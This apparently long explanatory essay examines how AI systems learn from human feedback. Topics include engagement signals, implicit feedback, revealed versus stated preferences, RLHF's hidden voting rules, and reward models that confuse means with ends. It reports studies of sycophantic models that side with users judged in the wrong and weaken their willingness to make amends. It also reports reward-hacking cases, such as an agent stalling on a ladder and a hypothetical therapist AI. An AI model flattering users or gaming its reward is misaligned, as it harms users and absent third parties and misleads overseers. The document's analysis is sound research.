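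The annotators' signal also became unreliable when the team optimised for it too strongly. For version 12, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The team interpreted this as overoptimisation and afterwards tried to keep the win rate below 65%. Annotators also disagree a good deal. Training raised one reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where three annotators were unanimous, but did not visibly improve accuracy on pairs that used the label of one randomly chosen annotator.

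Nie and colleagues don't report how large the four biases are, so their case against thumbs and continuation rests mostly on engineering experience. That experience is still useful evidence, because a company that wanted engagement had good reason to use these signals if they worked. But the remedy protects engagement, and the annotators who replaced the thumbs judged how engaging replies were. The team also tried to reduce "preachy" replies, which might well include telling a tired woman to go to bed.

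### What silence means

Most users give no rating at all, so companies would like to learn from what people do anyway, such as copying an answer or skipping it. The trouble is that someone may be delighted with a reply and do nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write this as

Y = Y* × T

where Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply, T is 1 if she is disposed to act on her opinion, and Y is 1 if she copies the reply. A copy requires both. Silence could mean that she disliked the reply, that she isn't someone who copies things, or both.

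Suppose an assistant gives 100 factual answers and 100 conversational replies, and people like 60 of each. They copy half the factual answers they like, but only a tenth of the conversational replies they like, since they seldom need to paste a chat into a document. The log then contains 30 copies of factual answers and 6 of conversational replies. A reward model that treats not copying a response as disliking it will learn that people like factual answers five times as often as conversational replies.

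Propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing the number of copies by the probability that a satisfied user would copy that kind of reply. The 30 copies become 30/0.5 = 60 estimated likes, and the 6 copies of conversational replies become 6/0.1 = 60. The correction depends heavily on that probability. If the designer believes that satisfied users copy a fifth of conversational replies instead of a tenth, the second estimate falls to 30. The estimate is also unstable when copies are rare, since at a probability of 0.1 one extra copy adds ten likes.

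Weighting the copies recovers the totals, but it does not identify which of the silent users were pleased. The method of Wang and colleagues estimates this for each reply. In the example, the chance that a person liked a conversational reply that she didn't copy is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.57

so the reward model trains on that reply as 57% liked and 43% disliked. For an uncopied factual answer the figure is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The method starts from rough estimates of liking and of readiness to act, computes these fractions, uses them to improve both estimates, and repeats.

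To test it, Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings and simulated users who responded to only some of the replies they liked. On HelpSteer, their reward model explained 31% of the variation in the true preferences, compared with 12% for a model that treated silence as dislike and 6% for plain propensity weighting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 79%, 55% and 59%. Plain propensity weighting still counted silence as dislike in these tests, which helps explain why it gained so little.

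The feedback was simulated, however, and a harder problem is that the number of copies doesn't show how many replies people liked. If people copy six replies in a hundred, they may have liked 60 and copied a tenth of those, or liked 10 and copied six-tenths. The chance that they liked a reply they didn't copy is 57% in the first case and about 4% in the second. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these chances are correct, which copies alone can't establish. A company could get better evidence by asking a random sample of silent users what they thought.

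Even a perfect correction recovers only what people liked at the time. The woman really did like the midnight reply.

### What people click and what they say they want

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from behaviour and "stated" when a person reports it. Ranking by engagement treats a click or a long look as a revealed preference for more of the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users agreed with the choices Twitter's algorithm made based on their behaviour.

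In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

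Users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher overall than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the ratings vary), and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a company that measured only use would have counted it as a success despite users' lower satisfaction with political content.

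An alternative to ranking by engagement is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers, scoring a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and keeping the top ten. The re-ranked timeline was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. People may endorse their hostility on reflection, in which case ranking by stated preference will preserve it. The test used a small pool of tweets, about half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. Participants may also have tired of answering the same questions for every tweet.

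The simulation did not show how people would respond to living with a different feed. A field test reported by Northwestern University (2026) comes closer to showing this. Researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological one and a "diversified" one. The diversified feed gave very frequent posters less prominence, and was less likely to show toxic posts and more likely to show constructive ones. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The diversified feed cut exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment of the platform. The researchers had decided beforehand which kinds of content to favour, and used the surveys to find out whether users minded.

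## Counting people who do not give the feedback

Thumbs, clicks and surveys come from the person using a system, but its replies also affect people who don't use it. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his partner and asks a chat assistant who was right. Reply A tells him he did nothing wrong. Reply B helps him see her side and suggests what he might say to her. The table gives made-up scores for how each reply changes each partner's wellbeing over the following weeks.

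| Reply | Asker | Absent partner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The man gives A the thumbs-up because it is one point better for him. A reward model that predicted his approval perfectly would also score A higher, although B's total is five points higher. Collecting more of his feedback won't help, because the data would still leave out the partner's −5.

A designer might also give extra weight to whoever comes off worse, as Hibbard did with unhappy people. Here, that strengthens the case for B. Doubling the lower score in each row gives A a total of −8 and B a total of 3. But suppose a third reply, C, gives the man +6 and his partner −1. C beats B by 5 to 2 on the plain sum, and still wins by 4 to 3 when the lower score is doubled. B wins only if the lower score is multiplied by more than 2.5. Somebody has to choose that weight, and the man's ratings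 don't show what it should be.

### Sympathy, commitment and impartiality

The man might still choose B, but his choice wouldn't show why. In *Rational Fools*, an essay against the assumption that people always act in their own interest, Sen (1977) distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's welfare affects his own, so that he feels bad if she is hurt. He acts from commitment when he does what he thinks is right even though another option would leave him better off.

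Suppose the man's wellbeing also rises or falls by a fraction s of his partner's. Reply A is then worth 2 − 5s to him and B is worth 1 + s, so he prefers B whenever s is above one-sixth. At s = 0.2, B is worth 1.2 and A is worth 1.0, so he is still doing what is best for himself when he picks B. A man without any sympathy might pick B because he thinks he owes her a fair hearing, and another might pick it to avoid a second argument. The record would show the same choice for all three. Their choices would probably differ if the partner had moved abroad and the man would never hear of her again. Fear of an argument would no longer be a reason to choose B, and sympathy might fade, but a commitment to fairness would still apply.

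A model that treats every choice as an attempt to maximise the chooser's satisfaction cannot represent commitment. It has to treat the fair-minded man's choice as a mistake, or as a sign that he enjoys being fair. Sen thought a single ranking of options was too thin a description of a person, and proposed adding metarankings, which rank the preference orderings themselves. The man may prefer A and still think it better to be someone who prefers B, just as the woman at midnight wants to go on talking but would rather not want to.

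Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, made a related distinction between a person's subjective preferences, which guide everyday choices, and his ethical preferences, which he has when he makes himself take an impartial view. One way to take that view is to imagine having an equal chance of being each person affected. In the quarrel, the expected score is then ½ × 2 + ½ × (−5) = −1.5 for reply A and 1 for reply B. The man can therefore prefer A as a party to the quarrel and B as an impartial judge of it. A perfect model of his approval would capture only his preference as a party and miss a moral view he also holds.

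Harsanyi also proved that, under two conditions, a moral ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for each person. One condition is that individuals and the moral judge all weigh risks consistently. The other, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto, is that a prospect at least as good for everyone is at least as good morally, and better if it is also better for someone. The theorem doesn't determine the weights or establish that the conditions are right. Rawls, from whom Hibbard had borrowed the principle of helping the worst-off first, started from a similar position of ignorance. His rule favours B, while Harsanyi's equal chance favours C over B by 2.5 to 1.

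### Flattery and the absent partner

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people in conflict with someone else. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

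They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either approved or disapproved. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things by apologising, improving the situation or changing their behaviour. The table shows how far approval moved the average rating on a seven-point scale, compared with disapproval.

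| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply style varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts but still clear. Willingness to repair fell by 0.22 to 0.75 points (95% confidence interval). Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

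Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they trusted the flattering model more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Training on such ratings would teach an assistant to give reply A. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. A warmer or more mechanical tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making an assistant sound less friendly would probably not solve the problem.

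The experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint had no neutral condition. The researchers instructed one version of the live model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. These effects are hard to separate because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some participants with real conflicts may also have been right, in which case being less willing to apologise is no loss. The researchers measured "dependence" as a stated intention to return, recorded minutes after one conversation. Studies would need to follow users for longer to measure actual dependence, and to ask the other person about any harm to them.

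### What RLHF does with disagreement

Even if the partner also gave feedback, somebody would have to combine her answers with the man's. RLHF usually pools everyone's comparisons in one reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what this does when people disagree for reasons the model can't see. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply wins against the alternatives. Borda count is an old voting rule, and RLHF applies it even if nobody at the company chose to use one.

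Suppose five raters compare a brief reply, a detailed one and a jokey one. Three rank them brief, detailed, jokey, and the other two rank them detailed, jokey, brief. The brief reply beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60%. The detailed reply wins 40% of its comparisons with the brief one and all of its comparisons with the jokey one, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore gives the detailed reply the highest score, although most raters prefer the brief one. Without the jokey reply, the brief one would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda count.

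Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant by asking its customers what they find helpful. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 students each lose 1 point when the assistant mentions the grant, because it clutters the answer, and the other 20 each gain 20 points. Mentioning it is better by 3.2 points per student on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the assistant learns not to mention it.

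More comparisons would not correct this. If the 20 students gained only 2 points each, mentioning the grant would lower the average by 0.4, and the comparisons would look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that the usual method ranks replies correctly by average utility if people's disagreements vary in the same way for every reply and the pattern is not too unusual. It is most likely to fail when one reply matters far more to a few people than to everyone else.

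Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a spread of possible scores. The designer can use the spread to see where people disagree, or be cautious and rank replies by its low end. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons judged helpfulness and half judged harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. With one version of their method, ranking by the low end reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

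Playing safe works less well for the grant, because the comparisons fit two readings that disagree about which reply is safe. If the model treats learning about the grant as a gain of 20 points, leaving it out looks safe, since that makes nobody worse off, while mentioning it can make someone worse off by up to 1 point. If the model instead treats missing the grant as a loss of 20 points, mentioning it looks safe.

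Some of the disagreement may not reflect preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency they found pushed ratings in particular directions, so it would not cancel out in a big sample the way random carelessness largely would.

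### Reasons to misreport

Raters who know how a company combines their answers may get a result they prefer by lying. In the example with five raters, suppose that two of the three who like the brief reply claim to prefer the jokey reply to the detailed one. The detailed reply now wins only 60% of its comparisons with the jokey one, so its average falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the brief reply, which the liars wanted, wins with 0.6. The reward model also overestimates how popular jokey replies are.

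Asking people how strongly they feel would help the low-income students, but it also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the assistant added up the stated scores in the quarrel, the man could claim that reply A was worth +10 to him, which would raise A's reported total to 5, above B's 2. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one strategic labeller can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case under an existing method for combining diverse feedback. They don't measure how often labellers do this. One anonymous rater among thousands has little to gain, but an organised group, or a user whose own assistant adapts to his ratings, has more to gain.

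A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this guarantee can greatly reduce the total benefit to labellers. They build on a classic theorem about voting to argue that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options. If the fixed labeller's favourite reply is worth 1 point to him and nothing to anyone else, while another reply is worth nearly 1 to everybody, a method that follows him achieves about a tenth of the possible total with ten labellers. In general, the worst case with k labellers is no better than 1/k of the optimum.

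They therefore accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature of a reply, such as its warmth, and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under cautious estimates of those medians. Suppose five people's weights on warmth are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the last person claims 100, the mean rises from 4 to 22 but the median stays at 3. The remaining gain from lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it, provided they cover the range of possible behaviour well.

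The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people at the extremes feel, even when they are telling the truth. For the 100 students, the median effect of mentioning the grant is −1, so mentioning it loses again. The proof that the method approaches the best average result assumes that the median is close to the mean when there are many labellers, which is false for these students. It also assumes that rewards are simple weighted sums of known features, that the system can adjust each feature independently, and that the labellers represent the whole population.

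*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses another strategyproof rule, random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and does what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report only matters if that person is picked. In the quarrel, this means tossing a coin between A and B, which gives an expected sum of −0.5, while always choosing B would give 2. The rule also requires the partner to be in the lottery.

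Payments can make honesty worthwhile while still selecting the reply with the highest total. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a rule that charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. If the man's false +10 makes reply A win, his partner gets −5 instead of +1, so he owes 6 points for a gain of 1. But when both are honest and B wins, the rule charges the partner 1 point, because without her report he would have had A. Few people would think it fair to charge her for avoiding harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments, which they consider often impractical.

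### Asking as citizens, adding panels and setting limits

One remedy is to ask people for their views as citizens rather than as customers. Instead of the usual question about which reply a person likes better, a company could ask her how assistants should answer anyone in a quarrel, given that she might be either the one asking or the one being discussed. This turns Harsanyi's impartial view into a survey question. A well-off student who skips information about grants might still say that an admissions assistant should provide it. But she gives up nothing by saying so, and she may know too little about being poor to judge how much the grant matters. Reflection also doesn't always make people impartial. When tweets were ranked by what Twitter users said they wanted, attacks on their political opponents remained about as common.

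Another remedy is to put the people affected on a panel. The man's partner can't join every conversation about her, but people who have been on the other side of such quarrels could judge the replies. Recruiting them takes time and money, and whoever selects the panel has a lot of power over the result. If low-income students hold a fifth of the seats and the company still trains on pooled comparisons, the grant loses by four to one, as before. The students need more than seats; they need a bigger say or a chance to explain how much is at stake for them. A small panel also gives each member more influence, and therefore more reason to exaggerate.

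A third option is to limit how much harm the system may do to anyone, whatever the total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues use one list of numbers, which they call a system's impact, to describe what the system does across all the questions it will face. They assume that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that reflect what that person cares about. Finding the system with the highest total welfare is then a standard optimisation problem, and a limit on anyone's loss is one more constraint. In the quarrel, a rule that nobody may end up below zero excludes A and C and leaves B, whose total welfare is 3 points lower than C's. Raising this minimum as high as possible gives the rule that puts the worst-off first.

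Such a limit is easy to state and check, but someone has to decide where to set it, and it protects only people whose losses the designer has estimated. To apply it to the quarrel, the assistant needs an estimate of the partner's losses, and all it knows about her is what the man has typed.

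## Fitting a reward model: ends, means and mistakes

Once a company has collected people's choices, its engineers turn them into scores, normally with a formula that economists and psychologists developed to describe how people choose. The formula is quick to fit and often predicts well, but it assumes that people make mistakes at random and judge a piece of behaviour only by what happens in it. Either assumption can make the reward model score behaviour wrongly.

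### From choices to scores

When a rater compares two behaviours A and B, such as two answers or two short clips of a robot moving, the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B), determines the predicted probability that the rater picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the S-shaped curve it uses is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

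L = −Σ [y log P(A over B) + (1 − y) log P(B over A)]

Here y is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if she picked B, and the sum is over all comparisons. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) counts a tie as half a choice for A and half for B.

Suppose 100 people compare the warm midnight reply with one that says goodnight, and 73 pick the warm one. If the two scores start out equal, every choice has a predicted probability of one half and the loss is 69.3. If the warm reply leads by 1 point, the loss falls to 58.3. If it leads by 2 points, the loss is 66.7, because the predicted probability of the 27 goodnight choices is too low. The loss is lowest at a gap of ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, where the predicted probability of choosing the warm reply is exactly 73%. The algorithm approaches this gap in small steps. The slope of the loss is 100P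 − 73, where P is the predicted probability of choosing the warm reply. It is −23 at the start, so the first step widens the gap. In practice the scores come from a neural network, so each step also changes the scores of similar replies.

The choices determine only the gap between the scores, so 5 and 4 would fit as well as 1 and 0. That is harmless when the system only has to rank replies. The assumption about the 27 and the 73 is a more serious problem. The formula describes a "noisily rational" chooser, who usually picks what is better by her own values but makes random mistakes, less often when more is at stake. But perhaps many of the 73 were tired, and after a night's rest would have said that the goodnight reply was better for them. Their mistakes would then all go in the same direction, and the reward model would score them as something people value. Biases in how companies collect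 ratings add further errors.

### Many explanations for the same conduct

The difficulty predates RLHF. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started with behaviour, assumed it was optimal, and looked for the reward, whereas reinforcement learning usually starts with a reward and looks for the best behaviour. They described the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms. This set never identifies a single reward, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Early methods therefore chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assumed noisy rationality, as the logistic formula does.

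Some of the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Watching a person in more environments can remove much of the rest if the person behaves optimally. But people don't always behave optimally, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how much harder this makes the problem.

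They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it. Here are five ways to do so for the woman who stays up until two.

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Talking more than sleep | She does what serves her values best |
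| Sleep more than talking | She gives in to whatever is pleasant now |
| Doing exactly what she in fact does | She takes the most rewarding next action |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits regardless of her values |
| Sleep more than talking | She does what serves her values worst |

All five fit what she did that night. More nights might count against the first two, for example if she starts putting her phone in another room. The third and fourth fit whatever she does, because they copy her behaviour into the reward or into the planner. The fifth reverses both parts of the first, and the reversals cancel, so it fits whenever the first does. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and does what the person did.

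A scientist faced with several theories that fit the data would normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behavior, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behavior alone. The third and fourth explanations add only a line or two to that program, so they are very close to the minimum length. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would have to state, for instance, how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what someone will pay, and why it has more effect for chocolate than for wine.

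They acknowledge that this last step is an argument, not a proof. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone who already knew the sensible explanation could design a language in which it is the shortest program. The reversal is harder to avoid, because reversing both parts takes very little extra code in any reasonable language. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to prefer a person's values to their exact opposite. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help either.

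The explanations all predict the same behaviour, but they call for different actions from an assistant. If the first row is right, it should keep talking, and if the second is right, it should say goodnight. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the result, draws a comparison with physics, where, by contrast, two theories that always predict the same thing are interchangeable in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from earlier work to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the data makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

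### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and weaknesses every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or choice. A system needs such assumptions too if it is to learn people's values.

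One approach is to assume a particular bias and estimate its size together with the person's values. Suppose an hour of talk is worth 2 to the woman and the sleep she loses by staying is worth 3, but she halves the value of anything that isn't happening now. At midnight the talk counts for 2 and the sleep for 1.5, so she stays. At noon both lie ahead and count for 1 and 1.5, so she plans an early night. Someone who sees only the midnight choice will conclude that she prefers talking, but someone who also sees the noon plan and assumes this kind of bias can work out that sleep matters more to her. Without that assumption, the same plan and choice could also come from a woman whose values actually change every evening. In 2015, Evans and colleagues built models of this kind, which estimate a person's preferences along with short-sighted planning or a bias towards the present.

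A second approach is to watch people on tasks where the goal is known, learn what mistakes they make, and assume that they make similar mistakes elsewhere. One can also start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the data, assuming that people are not too far from rational.

A third approach is to look inside the chooser. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could inspect it to see whether it estimated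 her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know what each part of the program represents, which is much harder to work out for a brain.

Asking people to explain their own mistakes is useful, but it still requires assumptions. People's answers about their values change with details as trivial as question order, and people have blind spots about their own biases. Trusting what the woman says at breakfast over what she taps at midnight is also a normative assumption, though it seems better than the ordinary reward model's assumption that tiredness pushes people in no particular direction.

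### Choosing with the future in mind

A reward model may misread a person even when she chooses rationally. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, in which case eating them is a terminal goal, wanted for itself. Or she may dislike the taste and eat them for her health, which makes eating them an instrumental goal, wanted for what it leads to. She would then be delighted with a healthier ice cream, and the assistant should look for one.

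How a reward model handles this depends on its theory of what people compare when they compare two clips. The usual theory is partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed regret, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible. When nothing is left to chance, it is

regret = V\*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

where V\* is the state value under the best policy. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, defended bootstrapped return, which adds to the rewards in the clip the chooser's own estimate V of what will follow it.

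Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fast car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before a bad crash. In the other, the car starts out in danger but ends up with only a scrape. The numbers below are made up.

| | Towards the wall | Away from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | 0 | −1 |
| State value at the start | 0 | −1 |
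| State value at the end | −10 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −10 | −1 |

The logistic formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer the car that is about to crash if it uses partial return, and that almost nobody will if it uses regret or bootstrapped return. Similarly, a person who gives a chat reply a thumbs-up may be judging what she expects to happen after the conversation ends.

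Knox and colleagues showed mathematically that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Partial return doesn't guarantee this in several settings, including when choices contain no noise and when each clip is a single step. The researchers also collected human preferences in a grid world, a simple simulated map. Regret predicted those preferences better than partial return did, and the resulting policies tended to serve people better.

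Choosing by regret is demanding, though. The chooser has to recognise good decisions, which gets harder as the task moves beyond her expertise. She also has to judge decisions separately from luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even when the ticket wins.

Regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choice between two clips if the clips begin in the same state, the environment is deterministic and the chooser's forecasts are correct. They can predict different choices when her beliefs are wrong. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a woman wants a robot to reach some treasure to its right. Clip A shows one step left, to the edge of the map, and clip B shows two steps right. She picks A because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. A system that assumes she chooses by regret and understands the map correctly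 has to explain her choice by a large reward at the left edge. A system that uses bootstrapped return can estimate r and V separately and attribute the error to V, because she overestimates the value of being at the left edge but still only wants the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. Some reward function must express her preferences about whole futures, and her choices between clips must agree with those preferences, given how she imagines each clip would continue. What she imagines need not be true. They also tested the method on two simulated people who had the same goal on a grid of 25 squares, but one believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward scale, which is a lot for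 25 squares, and the simulated people's choices matched the theory exactly.

Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, especially when expectations about the future carried a lot of weight. Whatever the person expects afterwards is then the same for both clips and cancels out. For the midnight assistant, using such pairs might mean asking people to compare two conversations that both end with the user going to bed at twelve.

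### Three states and a trap

Marklund and colleagues built a small example in which mixing up means and ends even a little does severe harm. This may be surprising, because a system that gets some reward for useful steps might be expected to take useful steps, and engineers often add such rewards deliberately to speed up learning.

There are three states, and in each the system can choose to move or stay. The first, the common state, gives a reward of 0. If the system chooses to move from there, it reaches the second state with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. The second state, the instrumental goal, gives a reward of −1. The system can stay there for any number of steps or move to the third state, the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns the system to the common state. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

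With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a system that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19 over 102 steps, an average of about 0.19 per step. In general the average is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), and no policy has a higher one. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

Suppose the system has a proxy that is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a reward of 1. Under this proxy, the good cycle averages 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal averages 1. A system that maximises the proxy will therefore stay there, scoring 1 by the proxy but −1 by the true reward, the worst possible result. Any proxy reward above 20/101, or about 0.2, at the instrumental goal is enough to cause this. The terminal goal still has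 by far the highest reward, but the system can't return to it often, and it can collect the smaller reward at every step.

The theorems make this general, within limits. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ conflates reward and state value to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*

so that β = 0 would be the true reward and β = 1 pure state value. Theorem 1 says that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, every policy that maximises the proxy averages −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a β of just over 6% is sufficient. The reason is that V\* rates the two goals almost equally. Measured from the common state, the instrumental goal has a state value of 18.6 and the terminal goal 19.8, so even a small share of V\* adds a good deal to the reward for standing one step short.

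Theorem 2 explains how such a proxy could arise. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, while the engineers fit the usual partial-return model. Suppose also that raters compare single steps from the same starting state, the compared pairs link all the states together, and the data are unlimited. The reward from the starting state is the same for both options and cancels out, so the choice depends only on how promising the two next states look. The fitted model can represent that difference only as a difference in reward, so the reward it learns is the person's V plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

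Theorem 3 combines the two. It assumes that people's state values are the correct ones, V\*, and that engineers learn from them in the way just described. The resulting policy in the three-state example then averages −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, provided M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/100 that threshold is about 1.01, so the terminal goal hardly needs to be special. The people in this theorem make no mistakes about the future, so the failure comes entirely from how the engineers interpret their choices.

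These results come from one tiny environment. Marklund and colleagues have no general theorem, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward models. With longer clips, the usual method learns some mixture of reward and state value instead of pure state value. They name two features that make trouble likely: a very rewarding state that the system can't visit often, and a promising but unrewarding state that it can visit freely.

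An experiment from 2018 shows something similar in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level, which ends the game. When a system was trained on a reward model learned from people, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist the urge to wash their hands for perhaps a minute, and then for longer and longer. A reward model fitted to therapists' transcripts might score each short success highly. A cured patient stops coming, so the system would earn more reward by producing one-minute successes forever than by curing the patient. A company would surely notice and correct this, but it would then have to keep finding other such cases.

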